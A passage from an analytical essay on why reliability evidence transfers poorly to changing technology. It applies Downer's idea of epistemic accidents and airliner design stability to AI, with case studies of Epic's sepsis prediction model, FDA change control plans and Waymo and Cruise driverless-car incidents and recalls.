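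Flight 243 does not fit this description. A single major structure failed from a known cause, metal fatigue. Perrow would have classed it as a component failure, which good engineering and management could in principle have prevented. Downer proposes the term "epistemic accident" for cases where engineers had good reasons for a belief that proved wrong, and he compares it with Perrow's normal accident on five properties.

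| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone foresee it? | No | No |
| Where is it more likely? | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Is the same accident likely to recur? | No | Yes |
| Does it challenge engineering theory? | Rarely | Yes |
| Can engineers learn much from it? | No | Yes |

The last three properties are connected. If an accident comes from a false belief about metal, it will recur until somebody finds the mistake, because the belief affects every aircraft built on it. An accident caused by a chance combination of stuck valves and hidden lights will probably never happen again, and it teaches engineers little new about valves. Two de Havilland Comets, early jet airliners, broke up within four months of each other in 1954. Investigators could not explain the first loss because the wreckage was in the sea. After the second,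 they recovered the wreckage and found that stress had concentrated at the corners of the square windows. Airliner windows have been rounded ever since. Flight 243 landed, so engineers could examine the fuselage straight away, and they changed maintenance methods to pay more attention to how cracks grow.

It is less clear whether anyone could have foreseen the accident. The NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance programme, while Aloha replied that it had complied with the regulator's requirements. The industry knew that some early 737s had imperfect skins that tended to crack, so someone might have asked how a badly bonded fuselage would age by the sea, even if nobody could have calculated the answer. Downer accepts that readers may explain the crash differently and says his argument does not depend on this case. He argues that if even the best engineering knowledge is fallible, and false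 beliefs sometimes cause accidents, then some accidents must be epistemic.

That is a sound argument that epistemic accidents exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. It also lets people describe an ordinary lapse as an honest mistake about the world. Downer acknowledges this danger but offers no rule for telling the two apart. A sensible check is whether the organization already had evidence against its belief. By that check, Flight 261 was not an epistemic accident, because the manufacturer had received reports of fast-wearing nuts for more than thirty years.

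### Why airliners are reliable anyway

Airliners are much safer than these gaps in testing would suggest. Regulators commonly require a critical system in an airliner to average a billion hours between failures. One test unit would take more than 114,000 years to run for that long. Even then, by the 3/*n* formula for clean records, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below one per billion hours. A thousand units tested at once would need more than 340 years.

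Engineers get around this with redundancy, which means including spare parts that can take over from one another. If each of two parts has a 0.0001 chance of failing during a flight, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in 100 million. Engineers can therefore test the parts individually and calculate the chance that both fail.

But the general formula is *P*(A and B) = *P*(A) × *P*(B | A), where *P*(B | A) is the chance that the second part fails given that the first has failed. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so a bird strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely. If *P*(B | A) is 0.01 rather than 0.0001, a double failure is a hundred times more likely than the simple calculation implies. Engineers have to estimate *P*(B | A), and their estimate again depends on what they think could go wrong.

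Yet the predictions for airliners have mostly been right. In a review of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, Downer calculates that the accident rate of 1929 would produce over 7,000 fatal crashes a year at today's volume of flying. By the late 1990s, a passenger who took a random airline flight every day would have had to fly for about 19,000 years before the chance of dying in a crash reached one half.

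Downer argues that regulators infer a new airliner's reliability from how earlier airliners have performed, not from tests, as their paperwork suggests. They judge that the changes will do no harm and assume that the new airliner will be about as reliable as its predecessors. This works because manufacturers change so little. Composite materials and electronic flight controls were both expected to save weight and fuel, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades. Downer calls this reluctance to change designs "design stability".

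Stability makes old experience relevant to new aircraft. Engineers also need what the historian Edward Constant calls recursive practice: investigating each failure and changing the design accordingly. Lessons from accidents tend to be very specific. The lesson of Flight 243 concerns certain rows of rivets with certain manufacturing faults in a certain climate, and would be little help to someone building a fuselage from a different material. In 1980 the head of the FAA told Congress that understanding aircraft was "a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process".

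Downer's evidence for design stability includes the supersonic airliner Concorde, which departed from the usual design in its wings, materials and much else. It had one serious accident in twenty-seven years, but only fourteen entered service, and together they made about 50,000 flights. One crash in 50,000 flights is compatible, with 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 to one in two million. The 19,000-year figure implies a risk of about one in ten million for an ordinary flight. Even at the lowest rate in that range, Concorde was less reliable than an ordinary airliner, though a single crash cannot establish that its unusual design was the reason.

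Downer's other comparison is with nuclear reactors. About 400 were operating in early 2011, in many different designs, and builders adapted even reactors of the same design to local conditions. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how different those reactors were from the ones elsewhere. Downer points out that if a failure of one design is irrelevant to another, its years of safe operation are irrelevant too.

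Downer's thesis would be stronger with a way to measure how much a design has changed. Slayton and Spinardi, whose study he cites, found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as radical. Downer takes this as a sign of how conservative the engineers are. But without an independent measure of stability, people may be tempted to call a design stable because it turned out to be reliable.

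A familiar design also doesn't protect passengers from careless work. When a section of fuselage called a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, described such a simple and preventable error as an anomaly with ominous implications. A stable design can explain how engineers learned what a sound airliner needs, but manufacturers still have to build each one properly.

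### When the design keeps changing

Downer's argument is a reason to expect more surprises from technology that is new and often changed. People have had little time to find out which of their beliefs about it are false, and each change may make some of what they have learned obsolete.

AI components can accumulate experience very quickly. A popular model may handle a million requests between updates, twenty times the number of flights Concorde made in its whole career. But even if users checked every result, that record would only partly apply to the updated version. This is true of driverless cars as well as language models that developers update on their own servers.

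Recursive practice is also harder with AI. Once investigators had traced Flight 243's failure to weak bonding, corrosion and rows of cracks, engineers knew what to look for on other 737s and could leave the rest of the aircraft unchanged. Developers who cannot work out why a model failed may have to add a filter or retrain the model, and retraining can have side effects.

Copying an AI model adds a further danger because every copy has the same weaknesses, and an unfamiliar kind of input could reach all of them on the same day. The 737s with poor bonding, by contrast, differed in age and in the routes they flew, so they would probably have failed years apart, and the first accident gave warning for the rest.

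Developers who often replace their models may also be tempted to use the nuclear experts' argument. After an incident, they can say that the model involved is no longer in use and that the new one is different. If that is true, they can't also count the old model's successes as evidence that the new one is safe.

This problem is more serious when the component has to be more reliable. Constant, and the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti, object that engineers need useful results rather than perfect truth, and that most technology works well enough. Downer largely agrees, but argues that a requirement of one failure in a billion hours leaves engineers almost no room to be wrong about the world. Many AI components don't need to be nearly that reliable. If a company can tolerate one bad draft in a thousand because an employee reads every draft, about 3,000 representative trials without a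 bad draft would be reasonable evidence that the model is good enough. The problem of relevance remains, because somebody has to decide what makes the trials representative, but a small mistake about this is much less likely to be disastrous.

### Slow adoption as a reply

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to worry less about the more demanding jobs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that organizations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical models. They think one important reason is that people find it hard to anticipate every condition under which a complicated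 model will operate.

This resembles design stability. An insurer that keeps using an old regression model gives up some accuracy but retains its experience of how the model fails. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that a system will have to perform well in less critical work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. Regulators and the fear of losing business would reinforce this caution. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan says that AI now has to "learn by doing", a process that took decades for self-driving cars.

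*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use such points to play down AI's impact. Their argument has a different weakness as a reply to Downer, since slow adoption does not guarantee a stable design. Aircraft manufacturers benefited from waiting for composites because the military's experience was with much the same kind of material. A hospital that waits ten years to buy an AI component gains much less from the delay if it then receives a new version every few months.

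Proving a system on easier work is also a test, so the problem of relevance applies to it too. A model may answer routine questions well for a year without ever encountering the rare combination of circumstances that makes a critical job dangerous. The trial is still worth doing because it would expose many ordinary faults, but it cannot show that the remaining faults are harmless.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer, which is to limit the damage. They recommend fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which stop it when it crosses a set threshold. Since nobody can be sure that a reactor meltdown is as unlikely as the calculations suggest, Downer similarly wants governments to study its consequences and reconsider where they build reactors and how they would evacuate people.

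Such measures require less knowledge of the component itself, but people must still understand how it might fail. The 737's tear straps were a fail-safe that did not work because the fuselage failed in a way their designers had not expected. A circuit breaker can likewise fail if it measures the wrong quantity. It is most dependable when it limits what the component can do regardless of what caused the failure, for instance by capping the size of any payment an AI component can make without a person's approval.

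How cautious organizations are is an empirical question. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential work, even where no regulation prevented it. But one of their own examples of why caution is necessary is a sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic, which hospitals were already using when its poor performance came to light.

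## The Epic sepsis model: hospitals finding a model's limits for themselves

By 2021 more than half of US hospitals and health systems used software from Epic Systems, the company behind the sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor mention. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Doctors need to treat it early, but its first signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, have many other causes. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018 to warn doctors of possible cases, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021), there was little published data on how accurate such tools were.

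### A score and a threshold

The first version was a penalized logistic regression, a statistical method much older than today's AI. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that Epic built it from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The software multiplies each item in a patient's record by a fixed weight and adds the results. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then converts this total, *z*, to a number between 0 and 1. "Penalized" means the fitting procedure favours small weights, which makes the model less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the data.

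Epic's software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and other records, and reports it on a scale from 0 to 100. Each hospital chose the threshold at which the software would send an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more patients with sepsis but produces more false alarms. The University of Michigan used a threshold of 6. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that this was within the range Epic suggested.

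This threshold is a working rule of the kind Wynne described. No medical theory yields the number 6. The right number depends on how many patients the nurses have time to examine and what they do when an alert arrives, and Epic could not know either when it built the model. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic itself says the right threshold depends on who receives the alert.

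The model otherwise had few of the properties that make AI components hard to understand. It was a simple statistical model, the sort that cautious organizations are supposed to prefer. Its weights stayed fixed, and the same record always gave the same score. Epic told MedCity News that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs.

### The Michigan validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalizations, or 7 per cent. The counts at a threshold of 6 are below, some of them calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

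| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model gave alerts for 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. It gave alerts in 18 per cent of hospitalizations, and only 12 per cent of the hospitalizations with alerts involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

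Doctors were already treating many of the 843 patients. Only 183 had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, and these are the patients an early warning is meant to help. That is about one in every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

The researchers' main measure was the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting a tie as half. A model that ranks every sepsis patient above every other patient has an AUC of 1, and random scores would give 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

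MedCity News made a common mistake in describing this result as classifying patients correctly 63 per cent of the time. At a threshold of 6, the model classified about 80 per cent of hospitalizations correctly. But a model that never gave an alert would have been right about 93 per cent of the time, because most patients don't have sepsis. This is why researchers prefer to measure how well a model ranks patients.

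The 0.63 differed from Epic's figures largely because the researchers and Epic defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic in essence trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it. He added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis isn't the one that matters to patients.

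The model's measured accuracy depends heavily on when its scores are counted. Its inputs included antibiotics, so the score rose after a doctor who already suspected sepsis ordered them. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital. It reports an AUC of 0.87 when researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. This is a plain example of Downer's problem of relevance. Epic's test was sound, but it did not resemble the use that mattered, which was warning doctors before they knew a patient had sepsis.

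Epic replied that the study "did not take into account the analysis and required fine tuning" that should precede real use. If this means choosing a better threshold, the reply is weak, because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. A hospital that changed it could trade missed cases for false alarms but could not improve the model's ranking of patients. Epic's stronger argument was that researchers at the University of Colorado had found the model more accurate than their existing warning score.

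The model's performance varied a great deal between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version's AUC in outside tests, so at worst it ranked patients slightly worse than chance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. A hospital could therefore learn little from another hospital's results about how well the model would work on its own patients.

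### The alerts of April 2020

Three to four weeks after the University of Michigan admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses were reporting too many sepsis alerts. The hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, calls the alerts spurious and attributes them to distribution shift. The pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, because many patients now had a fever from the virus, but the model's weights were still based on patients from 2013 to 2015. A co-author of the letter chaired the hospital committee that made the decision, so the account is well informed but not independent.

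Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, using a threshold of 6. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients a day, and 953 of them (9 per cent) triggered an alert. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients, but 1,363 of them (21 per cent) triggered an alert.

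Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of this rise. The cancellations cannot explain all of it, because even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14 per cent. The rest of the increase must have come from patients who were newly or more seriously ill.

The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, so the alerts may not all have been "spurious". More than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the pandemic's first wave went to intensive care or died, so many patients with high scores may have been in real danger. The hospital still had a good reason to stop the alerts, because staff had planned their response around bacterial sepsis, and that response may not suit a patient with a viral infection. A working rule includes what people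 do when an alert arrives, and that part can fail even when the model ranks patients correctly.

### What clinicians could notice

Nurses, not the model, raised the warning. They noticed the change because it gave them more work. If the pandemic had lowered the scores, they would have received fewer alerts, and the hospital might have taken much longer to find out. The operators at Lancaster were in a similar position when they looked at the clear river.

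The model's other failure, missing sepsis cases, was of this quiet kind, because a patient whose score stays low looks the same on the screen whether the model is right or wrong. The validation used scores from 2018 and 2019, so the model was already missing two-thirds of cases before the pandemic began. Nurses' reports were enough to stop the false alarms within weeks, but showing how many cases the model missed took a study of 38,455 hospitalizations, published in June 2021.

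Uneven feedback of this sort also tends to push a threshold up. Anand Habib, a doctor in San Francisco who wrote a commentary on the validation, said on a podcast that warnings appeared two or three times a day. One was for a patient whose lung disease had caused a fast heart rate and shortness of breath. Staff who see many such alerts have good reason to ask for a higher threshold, and they see nothing on the screen about the patients it would miss.

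Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to watch for predictions that conflict with their own judgement, and hospitals to make such conflicts easy to report. This is sensible but hard to apply, because a sepsis model is useful only when it alerts staff to patients they would otherwise overlook. Those alerts also conflict with the staff's judgement, so a single conflict doesn't show whether the model or the staff are wrong. An unusual number of conflicts is better evidence, and the Michigan nurses had roughly that.

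Clinicians may also become worse at judging for themselves. The letter mentions radiologists who came to rely too heavily on software for reading mammograms and detected less disease as a result. Many changes are also hard to notice at the bedside. A routine update to the records software can alter what a variable means, and a change in hospital payments can increase the number of patients whom doctors record as having sepsis. The letter recommends that a committee monitor the data and the model's accuracy as well as listen to staff. It also recommends running a model in a new setting before showing clinicians its scores.

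### The second version

These results are for a version that Epic has since replaced. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) quotes the company as saying that it began work on a new model in February 2021, months before the Michigan validation appeared, and released it in August 2022. The new model consists of many small decision trees, which the training procedure adds one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis that requires both a suspected infection and failing organs. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* cites company documents in which Epic recommends that each hospital train the model on data from its own patients before using it.

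The second version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new model did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. To make the sites comparable, they found the score at which the model would catch 60 per cent of cases at each site.

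| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Every site had adjusted the model to its own patients, yet the threshold needed to reach the same sensitivity still ranged from 14 to 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. Emory would have received many more alerts with Michigan's. Each hospital therefore still has to find its own threshold.

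Epic also warns hospitals that the scores are unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers left out sepsis cases that began within that hour without a blood count, which made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A hospital with slow laboratory results would therefore get less from the model than its AUC suggests.

The AUC also depends on which patients researchers include. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) silently ran a locally trained copy of the model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis the model was trained on. But about two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis, so most were easy to rank. Among patients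 admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Under two other common definitions of sepsis, the overall AUCs were 0.85 and 0.94.

Local training makes it harder for hospitals to learn from each other's experience, a drawback these figures don't measure. When every hospital used the same weights, they all had experience with the same model. Once each hospital trains its own, good results at Emory are weaker evidence about the version running in Michigan. Local training is probably still worthwhile, given how poorly the first version performed at new hospitals, but it leaves hospitals with more to check.

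Epic told the researchers that 95 healthcare organizations, with 731 hospitals in total, were using the new version of its sepsis model in August 2025, and that more than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

### How many hospitals check

Most hospitals that use predictive AI now report checking their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a US government brief, draws on a 2024 survey in which 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82 per cent had evaluated at least some models for accuracy, and 71 per cent had evaluated all or most of them. After putting models into use, 79 per cent evaluated or monitored them.

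These figures are probably too high. The hospitals assessed themselves, only about half of those invited replied, and "evaluated" can mean anything from reading the vendor's report to running a study like Michigan's. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports a lower figure for a narrower question. In an analysis of 2023 data, 61 per cent of hospitals using such models had tested their accuracy on their own patients. Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to do this than hospitals that bought them, according to the University of Minnesota, whose researcher Paige Nong led the work. The hospitals least able to find a model's limits therefore depend most on what others tell them about those limits.

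### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a procedure called a predetermined change control plan for models that developers expect to retrain. A manufacturer includes the plan in its application to market a device and, once the FDA has authorized the plan, can make the changes it covers without applying again. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) dates the final guidance to December 2024, and the FDA issued a version dated August 2025.

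Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* sets out the plan's three parts. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects. For a sepsis model, a plan might allow a hospital to retrain it every year on recent records, provided the new version reaches a stated AUC on patients it was not trained on. Agreeing on the test before seeing the result would make a bad result harder to explain away.

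Such a plan would not have detected the problem in April 2020, because it covers changes to the model, and it was the patients who had changed, not Epic's model. A plan might have let Epic release a retrained model sooner, but the company would have needed records of COVID-19 patients to train it on. Mass General Brigham used five months of records for its local training, whereas Michigan had less than four weeks of COVID-19 admissions when it stopped the alerts.

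A plan might not have exposed the poor results of 2018 and 2019 either. The time to question Epic's evidence would have been during the FDA's original review, before any planned change. If the reviewers had accepted billing codes as the definition of sepsis, a retrained model could have passed every test in the plan and still warned doctors too late. A plan is much better suited to the second version, where it could turn Epic's advice about local training into a requirement with a stated test.

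The plan is part of a marketing application to the FDA, so it doesn't cover a model if nobody submits an application for it. Sepsis software can go through that process, and STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that Bayesian Health has announced FDA clearance for its sepsis tool. But MedCity News found in 2021 that several hospitals were using algorithms to predict COVID-19 or its progression, none of which the FDA had cleared. When a hospital retrains a model that the FDA has not reviewed, the hospital and the vendor decide what tests the new version has to pass.

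## Driverless cars: writing the operating limits down in advance

Hospitals had to find the limits of Epic's model after they bought it, but companies that run driverless taxis in California have to state where and when their cars can drive before the cars carry paying passengers. This is probably the most thorough attempt yet to write down safe operating limits for a system with learned components. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States, and its record since 2025 is a good test of how much written limits can do.

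### The written domain

The operational design domain is the written list of conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to drive. California's regulations mention area, road type, speed, weather and time of day. The list matters because nobody is ready to take over. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the scale set by the engineering body SAE International, so within its limits the system does all the driving and must stop safely by itself if something fails.

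Waymo's operating domain is very broad. The company's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission, lists freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks, at every speed limit and every hour, in all rain and fog. The only weather it rules out for driverless cars is widespread snow or ice on the road. Maps show the permitted areas, and only the maps changed between the versions approved in March and November 2025.

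The filing also allows Waymo to restrict its cars further whenever it chooses, for instance at certain times of day or around certain road features. Within the limits the state approves, Waymo decides from day to day which of these "operating parameters" its cars must follow.

A list of places and weather leaves out most of what makes driving difficult. "City streets" covers both an empty street at noon and one where a school bus has stopped or the traffic lights have failed. A company could add such situations to the list, but only if it anticipated them.

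### Known and unknown situations

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with this gap. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, either because the design cannot cope with the situation or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. It sorts situations into four groups.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
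|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers have checked that the car copes | Engineers know that the car may cause harm |
| Unknown | The car would cope, but nobody has checked | The car may cause harm, and nobody knows it |

Engineers try to reduce both known and unknown dangers. They can test a known danger directly, then change the car or keep it away from places where that danger arises. To find unknown dangers, they drive long distances on real roads, vary simulated scenes at random and study incidents. Finally, the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

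Nobody can count the unknown dangers, so engineers judge how many remain by how often new ones turn up. It is reassuring if new ones become rarer as the cars drive more miles. But the table describes only one version of the software. An update can make a previously safe situation unsafe, and engineers who checked it long ago may still believe the car can handle it.

### When stopping safely does harm

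Developers cannot foresee everything, so they give the car a fallback. When the car meets conditions outside its limits, or something fails, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping out of the way of traffic. The idea is attractive because the software only has to detect the problem and get the car to a safe place, not solve it.

In October 2023 this fallback injured someone. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

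Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after that kind of crash, which is often sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

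The crash happened on an ordinary city street within Cruise's permitted domain. A fallback is supposed to protect people when the rest of the system makes a mistake, but this one relied on the same system to determine what the car had hit. Stopping and staying still requires less information than finding a better place to stop, but staying still is dangerous in some places, such as a freeway lane or a railway crossing.

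### School buses in Austin

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began illegally driving past school buses that had stopped for children with their red lights flashing. Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

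The feature had not caused this behaviour before, and better predictions normally help, but the combination caused the problem. In terms of ISO 21448, a situation that had apparently been safe became unsafe in mid-September, when most of the fleet received the new release. Waymo found out only when its cars passed buses.

Waymo then learned about its fault much faster than the airlines had learned about jackscrews. Its monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, engineers found the cause in October, and the company had corrected all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. It knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports.

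The school district in Austin, Texas, was less satisfied. It documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. An NHTSA official passed on the request in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the violations came after Waymo's 5 November letter reassuring the district about software updates. Waymo was still rolling out the update to its fleet for part of that time. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service and said its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

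The violations continued into 2026, and at least one had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. Its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Testing the software alone would not have revealed the whole problem, because the assistant's answer could override a correct decision to wait. Five human drivers also passed the bus, which supports Waymo's point that human drivers are a low standard.

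On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a review, covering 2,895 cars, of whether the correction had been adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened the review because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the correction was in every car. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, since the period includes the summer holidays and a citation requires someone to have seen or filmed the violation.

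### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights on.

Waymo's engineers had planned for dark traffic lights, and the cars treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the cars crossed 7,000 such junctions on the day of the power cut. But a car occasionally sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go. During the power cut, so many requests arrived together that the assistants fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

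A backlog of requests can build quickly. Suppose twenty assistants can each answer 60 requests an hour, for a total of 1,200. They can keep up if 1,000 requests arrive in an hour. If 1,800 arrive, 600 are still waiting at the end of the hour, and a car that sends a request then has to wait half an hour. This delay can occur even if each request is as easy to answer as on a normal day, so a test of one car at one dark junction would not have revealed it.

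Cars usually need help for unrelated reasons, but a power cut affects them all, much as one flock of birds can hit both of an aircraft's engines. According to an analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car as independent.

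Waymo told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It then updated the cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively", as Smart Cities Dive reports, and promised better emergency procedures. The update should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had thought worthwhile, and the company will find out only from use whether the new balance is right. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a bad response to a blackout, regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. That is a reasonable request in San Francisco, though the proof would have to come from simulations and drills.

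### Limits that Waymo rewrote in 2026

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo narrowed its "approved scope of operation" by changing its maps and adding restrictions for bad weather. It did not yet have a permanent solution, and the state-approved domain still included all rain. The recall covered 3,791 cars and software dating back to March 2022, so the problem was discovered after four years of driving. The restriction applied to faster roads, and in May Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

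Construction zones on freeways were harder to handle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In some cases the software had not recognized the construction zone, and in others it had given more weight to avoiding another hazard. Waymo stopped freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June, and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

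Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that incidents in closed lanes happened again in the autumn, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Two days later California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the department objected to the incidents partly because they followed the corrections made after May. The department will lift the ban when Waymo demonstrates that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also stopped driving on freeways in other states.

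The official approvals gave little warning of this. In August, between the June correction and the November ban, another state regulator approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger domain (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Freeways were on the list of permitted roads throughout.

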